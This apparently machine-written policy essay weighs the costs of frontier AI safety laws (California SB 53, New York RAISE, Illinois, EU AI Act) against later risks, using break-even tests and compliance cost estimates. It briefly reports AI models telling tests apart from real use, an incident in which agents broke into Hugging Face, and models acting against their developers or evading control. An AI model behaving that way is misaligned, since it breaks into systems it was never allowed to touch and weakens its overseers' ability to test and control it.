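# Weighing the present costs of AI safety requirements against later risks under competition

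## The decision and the quantities it depends on

A safety requirement is a legal or agreed duty to test, document, secure, monitor, delay or limit an AI model to reduce harm. Most of the requirements discussed below fall on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A requirement imposes costs from the day it applies, and analysts can estimate much of the cost in advance. The harm it targets may come years later or never, and may come despite the requirement. A legislator must therefore choose between imposing the duty now and waiting until the danger is clearer. A company that writes its own safety rules faces the same choice, but it bears the cost itself, while other people may suffer most of the harm.

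### The rules as of December 2026

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places most of its duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts their number at about five to eight. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it every year, and send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from its internal use of its models. Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report when it releases a model and must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state can seek up to $1 million per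 violation.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human involvement, or evading the control of its developer or user.

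New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same definition and requires nearly the same documents, but differs in how it is administered. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and large developers must register with the state and share the cost of running the programme. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the registration portal is already open, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

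Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its heavier duties start in January 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), explains that large developers must then publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the act. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit.

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Under a voluntary Code of Practice, developers of general-purpose models can comply by writing a safety framework, assessing and reducing the model's risks, and publishing at least a summary of the framework. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that the European regime covers more models than any American state law and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations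 of rights.

Congress has passed no equivalent. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still being revised at the start of December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The state laws mostly require developers to write, disclose and report. California's rules set no standard that a model must meet before release (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). That may change, since the state published recommendations on 18 November that include safety and security standards (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

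### Four kinds of cost

The compliance cost of a requirement is everything a developer gives up to meet it that it would not have given up otherwise. If a company would have published a framework without SB 53, publishing it is not a cost of the law. This matters a good deal here, since Brookings describes much of the law as codifying practices that the major companies already claim to follow, and Anthropic endorsed the final text on the ground that it largely matched what the company was doing.

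Direct cost is what a developer spends on staff, audits, evaluations and paperwork. For the annual Illinois audit, for example, the developer pays an auditor with expertise in frontier-model safety, and its employees spend time answering the auditor's questions.

The safety tax, which many authors call the alignment tax, is the performance, computing power or time lost by making a system safer. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, cites research in which filtering the training data kept models from learning about biological threats. If filtering also made the models worse at legitimate biology, that lost performance would be a safety tax, even though it would not appear in a compliance budget.

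Delay cost is the value lost because a model or its benefits arrive later. A developer that holds back a finished model for two more months of testing gives up two months of sales, and it may permanently lose customers if a less cautious competitor releases first.

The remaining kind of cost is the benefit users lose when a rule denies them a model, or some of its functions, altogether. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that blocked access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, for people who are not US citizens. The benefits those people would have gained from the models are a cost of the directive, and most of that cost does not appear in Anthropic's accounts.

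These categories can overlap, so simply adding them up will count some losses twice. When a release is delayed by two months, the developer loses revenue and its customers lose the use of the model. But the customers keep the money they would have paid, so the loss to society is the model's value to its users over that period minus the cost of supplying it.

The same care is needed when moving from one firm's costs to those of a whole economy, because some of the firm's losses are gains to others. If a developer loses $50 million in profit because its customers switch to an equally good rival product, society loses almost nothing, because the rival gains what the developer lost. A fine likewise moves money from a company to the state. An auditor's working year is a cost to both the firm and society, because the auditor could have spent it on something else.

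The harm is also shared unevenly. Bengio and colleagues note that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies have too little reason to invest in preventing them. If a developer expects to bear 5% of a loss through lawsuits and damage to its reputation, it will rationally turn down precautions whose benefits to the public far exceed their cost. Economists have long used this argument for regulating pollution, and it applies even when no one at the company is careless.

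### Hazard rate, expected loss and the break-even test

The hazard rate is the chance per month or year that a harm happens, given that it has not happened yet. If a harm's hazard rate stays at 1% a year, the chance of avoiding it for ten years is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90.4%, so the chance that it happens within the decade is about 9.6%. The expected loss is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. For a harm of $1 billion, a hazard rate of 1% a year means an expected loss of $10 million a year.

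Let p₀ be the probability of the harm over some period without the requirement, p₁ the probability with it, L the loss if the harm occurs, and C the cost of the requirement to society over the same period. The requirement is worth its cost if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C.

Dividing by L gives the break-even point: the requirement has to lower the probability of harm by more than C/L.

Suppose five large developers each spend $4 million a year on a new duty, so C is $20 million a year. Let L be $1 billion, the property-damage threshold in the state definitions of catastrophic risk. C/L is then 2%, so to break even the duty must lower the yearly probability of such an incident by two percentage points. If it would prevent one incident in five, the hazard rate has to be 10% a year. With a loss of $100 billion, a hazard rate of 0.1% a year is enough. The table gives the duty's yearly benefit, to be compared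 with its $20 million cost.

| Hazard rate without the duty | Benefit per year, loss of $1 billion | Benefit per year, loss of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.2 million | $20 million |
| 1% | $2 million | $200 million |
| 10% | $20 million | $2 billion |

Someone who puts the hazard rate at 1% should reject the duty if the loss is $1 billion, because the duty would cost ten times what it saves, but should accept it if the loss is $100 billion. An error in the cost estimate matters much less. If the true cost were $40 million, the break-even hazard rate would double, whereas the hazard rates in the table differ by a factor of a hundred. The share of incidents that the duty prevents is also a guess. If it were one in fifty, every benefit in the table would fall to a tenth of its size.

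Nobody has measured that share or the hazard rate. A road-safety agency can count crashes before and after a new rule, but there is no long record of the incidents that the state laws describe. Testing the models does not supply these figures either. Bengio and colleagues contrast AI with mature safety-critical industries, where systems often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, and report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Tests before release predict behaviour in use poorly, and models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they did. Developers also keep much of the relevant information to themselves, so the people best placed to estimate the probability have a stake in the answer.

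The size of the loss also depends on judgement. Valuing a life at $10 million, for example, puts the loss from fifty deaths at $500 million, and a different valuation would change that total. The European rules also cover harms, such as violations of rights, that have no agreed price.

The test is still useful because judging whether the likelihood of a catastrophe is above the break-even point is easier than estimating the likelihood itself. People who disagree about whether the hazard rate is 1% or 5% can both support a duty that breaks even at 0.1%. Their disagreement matters for a duty that breaks even at 3%, which is worthwhile only if the higher estimate is right.

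### The evidence dilemma and the Collingridge dilemma

A government deciding whether to wait for a better estimate of an unmeasured probability faces what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Acting on limited evidence may entrench rules that are ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to those risks.

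California's legislature has argued in these terms. In 2024 it passed SB 1047, which would have required safety protocols before training began, the ability to shut a model down, and outside audits. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, he accepted that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected to a solution that lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities." The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), which analyzes a draft of the successor bill, quotes the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* on the dilemma and presents the new bill as a lighter measure based on transparency.

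*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says SB 53 aims to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Developers disclose how they manage risk, the state can check their claims, and later rules can draw on the results. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly argues that mandatory transparency suits a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. On this view, a disclosure rule improves the estimate of p₀ for the next decision, a benefit that the break-even test leaves out. The size of that benefit depends on the quality of the disclosures. Developers write most of them, and Moses argues that their internal risk reports consistently underestimate threats and that independent outside evaluators should have more access.

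David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, had described a broader version of the problem decades earlier. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Collingridge dilemma*), and that by the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a young technology is still easy to alter, but its effects only show once people have deployed it widely and built it into social and economic life.

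Waiting improves the estimates of p₀ and L, as in the evidence dilemma, but the Collingridge dilemma implies that it may also raise C and reduce what a rule can achieve. A small number of AI models already underlie many applications across many sectors. Withholding such a model before release disappoints prospective users, but withdrawing it two years later would break the products that other companies have built on it.

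There are reasons to doubt that the dilemma always holds. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify three assumptions behind it, about the order of events in time, about knowledge and about who has the power to act, and they question all three in light of how science and industry now work. Collingridge also criticised the dilemma and proposed ways to keep a technology controllable. With AI, the timing in particular is less clear-cut than his sentence implies, because developers release new models often and each release is another chance to make changes. Rules can also become entrenched, so an early mistake in regulation may be as hard to undo as a late one in technology.

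### Time and rivals

The break-even test compares a requirement with no requirement, but a legislator is usually choosing between acting this year and acting later, and the inputs may change in between. Suppose the hazard rate in the example is 1% now and will be 20% in four years, with a loss of $1 billion. The duty fails the test today, with a benefit of $2 million against a cost of $20 million, and passes it in four years, with a benefit of $40 million. Waiting therefore seems better, and it would also preserve the option value of deciding with better information. But some duties take years to put in place, so a legislature that starts only when the test is passed may get its protection several years late. The committee's proposed amendments to SB 53 in July 2025, for example, would have postponed mandatory audits until 2030 to give an industry of AI auditors time to grow.

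The test also treats the cost and the reduction in risk as fixed, whatever other developers do. Suppose each of the five developers accounts for two percentage points of a 10% hazard rate, and one adopts the duty alone at a cost of $4 million a year. If it keeps all its customers, it cuts its own two points by a fifth. With a potential loss of $1 billion, that reduction is worth $4 million a year, so the developer breaks even. If half its customers leave for rivals without the safeguard, the risk from their use moves with them. The benefit falls to $2 million a year, the cost is still $4 million, and the developer has also lost half its business.

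## How compliance cost figures are made and why they differ

The $4 million a year in these examples is an invented number. To arrive at a real one, an analyst lists the tasks that a duty creates, estimates how many hours each will take, multiplies the hours by a wage, and adds any fees for outsiders such as auditors. The result is the direct cost for one company or one AI system. For a whole economy, the analyst also needs the number of systems that fall under the rule and the business-as-usual share, the part of the work that companies would do without the law. In symbols,

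total direct cost = N × s × (1 − b) × (h × w + f)

N is the number of AI systems, s the share of them that the rule covers, b the business-as-usual share, h the hours of work per system, w the hourly wage and f the outside fees. Most of these terms are multiplied together, so modest disagreements compound. If one analyst's values for s, h and w are each twice another's, and both ignore outside fees, their estimates differ by a factor of eight. Wages are the only term that analysts can look up before the rule takes effect.

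### The direct cost of one frontier model

The most detailed public estimate for frontier models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, from December 2023, when European negotiators were settling the final text of the Act. It estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, which would have required developers of general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks, involve independent experts, write technical documentation and run a quality management system (written procedures for checking their own work). The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, chose this draft because it was the strictest under negotiation. The analysis put this cost at 1.34% of the investment needed to build a model trained with 10²⁴ computing operations, and at 0.07% for a model trained with 10²⁶. No private developer had reached the higher level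 at the time, and it is now the threshold in California's SB 53.

For the smaller model, internal evaluation takes five extra employees three months. Three are legal and operations staff paid €200,000 a year each, and two are researchers paid €424,906 each, the highest salary for such work that The Future Society found in an Anthropic job advertisement. Three months' pay for all five is about €362,500.

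External evaluation lasts a month, during which outside experts work ten days at $3,000 a day. The developer provides the equivalent of one and a half employees to assist them, and other charges are €30,000. The total is about €92,000 per evaluation. The Future Society then assumes that one model in ten fails and needs a second evaluation, which raises the expected cost to €101,162.

The remaining €360,000 pays for documentation (€30,000) and the quality management system (€330,000), both at prices from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment. For the larger model, The Future Society assumes that both kinds of evaluation take longer and that nine in ten models fail the first external evaluation.

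| | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| External evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €823,662 | €1,414,243 |
| Investment in the model | €60.7 million | €1,992.5 million |
| Compliance as a share of investment | 1.34% | 0.07% |

(€823,662 is 1.36% of €60.7 million. The published 1.34% results if compliance spending also counts as part of the investment.)

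Between the two columns, the cost of compliance rises by a factor of 1.7 and the investment by a factor of 33, so the percentage falls because the investment grows much faster. The Future Society counted the full purchase price of the chips and other hardware as part of the investment, although a developer can reuse the chips for later models. It defended this choice by arguing that capital is the bottleneck, since cloud companies often had no cluster large enough to rent out for a training run of this size.

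Charging each model only for the hardware it uses up would give higher percentages. If a training run used up a tenth of the hardware's value, for example, compliance would cost 1.9% of the investment in the smaller model and 0.58% for the larger one, which is about eight times the published figure for the larger model. Staff costs matter more for the smaller model, where they make up two-thirds of the investment. The Future Society set them at half of what OpenAI spent on staff in 2022, whatever the size of the model. For a company with a quarter of those staff costs, compliance would cost 2.8% of the investment in the smaller model rather than 1.34%.

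Legislators have also judged compliance costs against the cost of training a model. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, in its analysis of the vetoed SB 1047, called the requirements "not onerous", partly because they applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Stating the cost of a duty as a percentage of training costs helps show whether a developer can afford it, but the break-even test requires the cost in euros or dollars. This is because a duty that costs €1.4 million and prevents nothing wastes the same amount regardless of how much the developer spent on chips.

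### What the direct cost leaves out

The Future Society described its figures as preliminary and made several assumptions that raise them. It used San Francisco salaries, which it put at two to three times the European level, and counted the five evaluators as additions to the safety testers developers already employed. It also assigned the full cost of a new quality management system to a single model, although a company can reuse the system for its next model.

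The estimate covers the staff who check and document a model, but not the cost of delay, or of a model that performs worse or needs more computing power because of its design. Article 28b would have required developers to design their models to be interpretable (so that people can understand how they work) and corrigible (so that people can correct them). Even a small design cost of this kind could exceed the whole direct cost. If the duties had raised the hardware needed for the larger model by 2%, the extra hardware would have cost about €39 million, or 27 times the €1.4 million in the table. The monitorability tax, the extra cost of using AI systems whose written reasoning people can read and check, is another example.

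The Future Society's estimate omits the cost of delay, even though its assumptions imply some delay. The Future Society assumed that an external evaluation of the larger model takes three months and that most models need two evaluations. It counted the fees for the second evaluation but no loss from the months in which the developer may be unable to sell the model. That loss may be small if the developer can run the evaluations while finishing the product, but it can be far larger than the fees if the developer must wait for the result.

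Suppose, again for illustration, that the smaller model would earn €20 million a month after running costs, and that a better model will replace it on a fixed date. Releasing it a month late then costs the developer €20 million, about 24 times the €823,662 of direct cost. If the model would instead sell for a full year whenever it came out, the delay would only postpone €240 million of earnings by a month. At 10% annual interest, that would cost the developer about €2 million, still more than twice the direct cost.

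Costs like these can change the result of the break-even test. If five developers each spend €1 million a year on a duty, and the potential loss is €1 billion, the duty has to lower the yearly probability of the harm by half a percentage point to break even. If the duty also delays one release a year from each developer, and each delay costs society €20 million, the required reduction rises to 10.5 percentage points.

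The Future Society called the compliance costs "negligible" and recommended binding requirements stricter than those being negotiated. Its arithmetic supports calling the direct cost negligible, at least for companies with hundreds of millions to invest. It also claimed that stricter duties would not hinder innovation, but that depends on whether the duties would cause delays or affect performance, which it did not estimate.

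Interviews suggest that companies notice these other costs. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups affected by the AI Act. The themes included high compliance costs, longer development times and a tendency to avoid AI or high-risk products altogether. The sample is too small to show how common these reactions are, and companies have an interest in reporting them while the EU considers changing the law. But a firm that drops a product to avoid the rules spends nothing on compliance, so an estimate based on hours and wages would put its cost at zero.

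### The €31 billion figure for the EU AI Act

Two cost figures disputed in 2021 were far apart even though they started from the same study. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, announced that the AI Act, then a proposal, would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, put the annual cost at €10.9 billion by 2025 and predicted that investment in AI would fall by almost 20%. He presented the total as incomplete because it left out opportunity costs such as slower productivity growth.

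The total drew on a study by CEPS, a Brussels research institute that had worked with two consultancies to support the Commission's impact assessment. CEPS had estimated that compliance could add up to 17% to the cost of an AI system. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS accused the Center of misusing that number. It thought the Center had probably multiplied 17% by an upper estimate of all AI investment between 2021 and 2025. That estimate would have been about €182 billion, since 17% of it is €31 billion.

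CEPS objected to two steps. The first concerns coverage, the term s in the formula. Most of the proposed duties applied only to systems that the Act classed as high-risk, such as software that grades students or decides school admissions. CEPS assumed that these made up 10% of AI systems, and the Commission expected between 5% and 15%. If high-risk systems cost about as much as others, a 10% share reduces the €31 billion to €3.1 billion. The Center had estimated that high-risk sectors made up about 35% of the economy by value. Even that share would reduce the total to about €11 billion, and CEPS considered 35% far too high because the proposal covered only particular uses within a sector.

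The other step is to account for the business-as-usual share, b, which is the part of the required work that companies already do. The 17% applies to a company that meets none of the requirements. Most companies try to make their systems accurate even without a law, so the law adds less than the full amount. If companies already did half the required work (an illustrative figure, since CEPS gave no single number in its reply), the €3.1 billion would fall to about €1.6 billion, a twentieth of the Center's total.

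Mueller answered that the debate depended on what fraction of systems would count as high-risk. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'*, he cited a passage in the Commission's own impact assessment stating that the definition would determine how much of AI spending went to compliance. He was right about this. Legislators were still negotiating the definition, and the Commission's range of 5% to 15% already lets the cost vary threefold. CEPS conceded that researchers could reasonably challenge its 10%. But uncertainty about the share is a reason to publish a range, whereas the Center's headline figure corresponds to the extreme case in which every system is high-risk.

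The two sides also treated quality management systems differently. CEPS had estimated that a new one costs between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The Center told small businesses to expect costs of up to €400,000, which CEPS suspected was the sum of the higher set-up figure and a year's maintenance. According to ITIF, Commission staff said that the impact assessment left this cost out because most companies making AI systems already had such a system, so counting it would be "misleading". Mueller, who opposed the Act, counted it, and so did The Future Society two years later, although it favoured stricter rules. The set-up cost included in an estimate can therefore range from nothing to €330,000, depending on whether the analyst believes companies already had a system.

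The Center's example of a small business also shows how the choice of denominator changes the percentage. It described a firm with a turnover of €10 million that would lose about 40% of its profits to the €400,000 cost. The same cost is 4% of the firm's turnover.

Later papers repeat the 17% figure without the conditions that CEPS attached to it. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), which argues that software will have to do much of the compliance work, reports that the AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost, and gives an upper figure of €400,000 for some systems. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a test of how well language models judge compliance, states that an assessment costs €7,500 per system and accounts for up to 17% of a project's cost. Both of these figures could be true only of a project that cost about €44,000. The €7,500 is the price of an assessment,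 whereas CEPS's 17% was an upper estimate for all the main duties together.

### Hours, wages and the number of firms in California

California's new privacy rules on risk assessments are much broader than its frontier law, but their official cost estimate is unusually easy to break down into its parts. The rules require a business to assess the risks when, for example, it sells personal data or uses automated technology for significant decisions about people. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines the estimate, which economists prepared for the state. After talking to people in industry, the economists assumed that each business would need 120 hours in the first year. They priced an hour at $56.40, the simple average of the wages of an office worker, a compliance officer and a lawyer, for a total of $6,768 per business.

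The economists did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses covered by the state's privacy law would have to do an assessment. They calculated the cost for a quarter of them ($89 million), half ($177 million) and all ($354 million), and used the average, about $207 million. Rinehart objected that an average of three scenarios is not a best guess. He added that small businesses often hire consultants for such work, at around $148 an hour, which raises the cost per business from $6,768 to $17,760.

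Rinehart then questioned the 120 hours. He asked three language models (ChatGPT, Claude and Grok) to act as a compliance officer and estimate the time needed. Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580 hours for the first year. For later years they estimated 150 to 240 hours a year, compared with 18 to 36 in the official estimate. He concluded that officials may systematically underestimate the burden.

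This is weak evidence. The rules were new, so the models had no records of what businesses spent, and a model playing a compliance officer may reproduce the complaints about paperwork in its training data. The answers also differ. ChatGPT's range for the first year was 90 to 250 hours, which includes the official figure. For a proposed federal reporting rule, Claude estimated 1,140 hours and ChatGPT estimated 280, while the official figure was 333. Rinehart called all the estimates "heroic" and presented the exercise as a "gut check".

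His long-run totals also deserve caution. He put the official cost of the risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion over ten years. But the inputs he quotes, $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million in each later year, add up to less than $800 million before discounting.

It is still reasonable to doubt official estimates of paperwork. Rinehart cites a 2018 review in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that one estimate was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often relied on the judgement of individual staff and rarely checked the result afterwards. In the Californian case, the possible errors multiply. If the calculation uses a quarter of the businesses, 120 hours and the official wage, the first-year cost is $89 million. If it uses all of the businesses,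 580 hours and a consultant's rate, the cost is about $4.5 billion, fifty times as much for the same rule.

### Figures for the frontier laws of 2025 and 2026

The federal reporting rule whose cost the language models estimated is closer to the duties in SB 53. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, proposed that companies with the most advanced models or the largest computing clusters report to it every quarter. It estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year in total, for "between zero and 15 companies". Rinehart's figure of 333 hours per company is that total divided by 15. With five companies, it would be 1,000 hours each. Industry associations told the bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company told a trade publication that the rule could cost a company between $570,000 and $815,500 a year, but her firm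 does not develop frontier models.

Official analysts have mostly estimated what the state laws would cost the government. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 lists possible costs for the University of California, which might have to run a public computing cluster, and for the Labor Commissioner, who would enforce the whistleblower protections. In January 2026, the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot measure that would create a commission to oversee frontier developers. It expected the commission to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, generally covered by fees and penalties from companies. It said companies might change their research and investment in response, but that the outcome was uncertain. Fees of that size would exceed The Future Society's estimate even before companies hired anyone to work on compliance. If the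 commission cost $20 million a year and seven developers split the bill equally, each would pay almost $3 million.

None of the large developers appears to have published what it spends on complying with these laws, but one related cost is public. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, investigated the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigation used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for model use, and that METR ran it on credits OpenAI had paid for. Investigating an incident is a different task from evaluating a model before release, but the computing alone cost about as much as The Future Society had allowed in 2023 for all external evaluation of the largest models. That estimate was almost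 entirely for human labour, with €30,000 per evaluation for everything else.

The yearly audits in Illinois will add to compliance costs from 2028. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that the auditor must have no financial conflict of interest and must examine the developer's internal controls as well as its compliance. Few organisations today have both that independence and the required expertise, so fees may start high and fall as more auditors enter the market.

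### Whether forecasts of regulatory cost run high

Little is known about what AI rules have cost in practice, so the best available guide to errors in cost forecasts is the record of older rules. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999) compares regulators' forecasts for 25 environmental and workplace-safety rules with later studies of the same rules. It counts a forecast as accurate if the later figure fell within the forecast's stated margin of error or within 25% of the forecast. Overestimates were more common than underestimates for both total cost and cost per unit of pollution removed, though the paper is inconsistent about the numbers. The abstract says that regulators overestimated the total cost of 12 rules and underestimated that of 6, but the results table gives those numbers for cost per unit. For total cost, the table shows 12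 overestimates, 2 underestimates, 5 accurate forecasts and 6 cases with too little evidence to judge.

The best-known explanation is that companies find cheaper ways to comply than predicted. When US regulators planned the phase-out of CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, nobody could yet produce one of the main substitutes commercially. A few years later, most new American car air conditioners contained it. Sometimes the innovation is very simple. Before officials set a limit for the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle, they expected that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but the farmers took various precautions and had to destroy only three.

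After a 1976 rule on coke ovens, industry spent far less than forecast, mainly because many plants did not fully comply. In such cases the public pays less but also gets less protection. Harrington and colleagues found that regulators often overestimated how much pollution a rule would remove, and so overestimated both its costs and its benefits. For the two main federal agencies in the sample, forecasts of the cost per unit were too low about as often as too high.

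Agencies' own practices also push their cost estimates up. They often soften a rule shortly before adopting it and do not always recalculate the cost. They may deliberately estimate the highest plausible cost, because an underestimate could embarrass them or weaken the rule in court. Companies have a strong reason to complain about estimates that are too low, but nobody presses the agency to correct those that are too high.

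In *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, Simpson (2011), an economist at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), argued that overestimating the costs of most rules does not prove bias. Costs are probably skewed, meaning that most rules turn out fairly cheap and a few turn out extremely expensive. If nine of ten rules will cost $50 million each and the tenth will cost $550 million, and nobody can tell in advance which one that is, the right forecast for each rule is the average, $100 million. That forecast will be too high for nine of the ten rules, but the ten forecasts will add up to the right total.

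Dividing forecasts by outcomes causes a similar problem. Suppose a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, and the regulator correctly forecasts the average, 100. The forecast is twice the outcome in one case and two-thirds of it in the other. The average ratio is 1⅓, which looks like an overestimate of a third even though the forecast has no bias.

Simpson then tested for bias. He found only 18 rules, eight of them Dutch, with usable forecasts and later figures for total cost, and fitted a line relating the later figures to the forecasts. Unbiased forecasts should give a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. He obtained 0.948 and −0.092, both within one standard error of those values. Individual forecasts were much less accurate than this result suggests. The ratio of forecast to outcome ranged from 0.207 to 11.2, so one rule cost almost five times its forecast and another less than a tenth.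 Simpson cautioned in the published version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2014), that failing to find bias in scarce and noisy data is not a strong reason to believe that there is none.

Later reviews have not settled the matter. After several decades of research, economists know more about why cost forecasts are wrong than about how large the errors are on average. *Retrospective analysis of US federal environmental regulation* presents nine case studies with 34 comparisons, which suggest a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021), an EPA working paper, examines peer-reviewed evidence on 13 important EPA rules. For nearly 70% of the rules, companies complied in a substantially different way than the agency had expected. Only a few of the studies provide evidence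 on a rule's total cost. The journal version, *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2023), counts 28 studies of those 13 rules.

### How far this evidence carries over to AI

Several of the mechanisms probably do apply to AI rules. Harrington and colleagues found that flexible rules tend to cost less than forecast, because companies can look for the cheapest method. Regulators overestimated costs for seven of the eight rules in their sample that used market incentives, such as tradable pollution permits. SB 53 has no such incentives, but it lets developers write their own safety frameworks, which gives them plenty of room to cut costs. Much of the compliance work is testing and writing, which AI systems may increasingly do. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* predicts that this automation will become necessary.

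AI rules also change between draft and law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes how the new law dropped SB 1047's outside audits and pre-training duties. An estimate made for the vetoed bill would overstate the cost of the law that replaced it. The Future Society's figures likewise apply to a draft article that never took effect in that form.

There are also reasons to expect forecasts of AI compliance costs to be too low. A power station with equipment to clean its exhaust faces roughly the same task every year, but a frontier developer has to evaluate a more capable model each time. The Future Society assumed that internal evaluation takes a third longer whenever training computation grows tenfold, which is a guess. If the work grows faster than that, costs will rise even as each test gets cheaper. Harrington and colleagues mention a similar worry about Superfund,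 the American programme for cleaning up toxic waste. Its critics argued that it began with a few large sites and grew far bigger. A list of individual rules and their forecasts would miss such growth.

The source of a forecast also matters. The studies above mostly assess forecasts by government agencies, while the best-known AI figures come from organisations that were campaigning for or against a law. Simpson describes a 1997 study of twelve rules that concentrated on estimates by the affected industries. Every estimate was too high, and eleven were more than double the eventual cost. This is a reason to distrust high figures from companies, but it does not justify cutting the Center for Data Innovation's €31 billion by a standard percentage, because the main fault in that figure was the number of systems it covered. It also does not confirm The Future Society's low figure, which came from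 supporters of regulation.

Harrington and colleagues also measured only direct costs, leaving out the attention that managers divert to compliance and the innovations that companies never make. They cite models of the whole American economy in which the long-run cost of regulation to society is 30% to 50% higher than direct spending. For frontier AI the gap could be much wider, as the example of a month's delay suggests, and accurate forecasts of pollution equipment costs would not reveal it.

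Regulators could get better evidence by planning the later study when they adopt the rule, as Fraas and colleagues recommend, and deciding then what to measure and which data they will need. Illinois could do this before its audits begin in 2028 by asking the handful of large developers to record staff hours, audit fees and how many days, if any, an audit delayed a release. The developers would also have to report what they were spending before the law. Otherwise, the share of costs that counts as business as usual will remain as disputed as it was in Europe.

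The timing of a rule also affects its cost. Industry searched hard for substitutes during the two years the US government spent preparing the CFC rule. Harrington and colleagues suspect that when a rule costs less than companies had warned, the delay their warnings caused is sometimes part of the reason. Such a rule might have cost nearly as much as forecast if regulators had imposed it immediately.

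## What changes while a requirement is delayed

The break-even test depends on p₀, the probability of harm without the requirement, which can change while a legislature waits. Developers train more capable models, more people use them, and safety researchers learn more. Some changes raise the risk and others lower it, so a p₀ estimated today may be badly wrong by the time a rule takes effect.

### State hazard and step hazard

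*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of slower AI development, separates two sources of danger. State hazard comes from the models already in use and depends on how capable they are. It builds up every month, because each month they have another chance to act against their developers' intentions. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It builds up with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Gan credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and applies it to an irreversible loss of human control over AI, but it also applies to criminal misuse.

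In Gan's model, the hazard rate at any moment is

[h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model, and Ḟ is how fast it is rising. The function h gives the state hazard per month, and k gives the step hazard per unit of capability gained. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which lowers both hazards in the same proportion.

Suppose developers are about to make four advances, each with a step hazard of 1%, and the models in use have a state hazard of 0.1% a month throughout. At one advance every three months, the steps contribute 4% and twelve months of use contribute 1.2%, for a total of 5.2%. (Hazards this small can be added.) At one advance every six months, the steps still contribute 4%, but two years of use contribute 2.4%, so the total rises to 6.4%. To bring it back to 5.2%, people would have to use the extra year to make the models safer, cutting the hazards on the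 slower path by about 19%.

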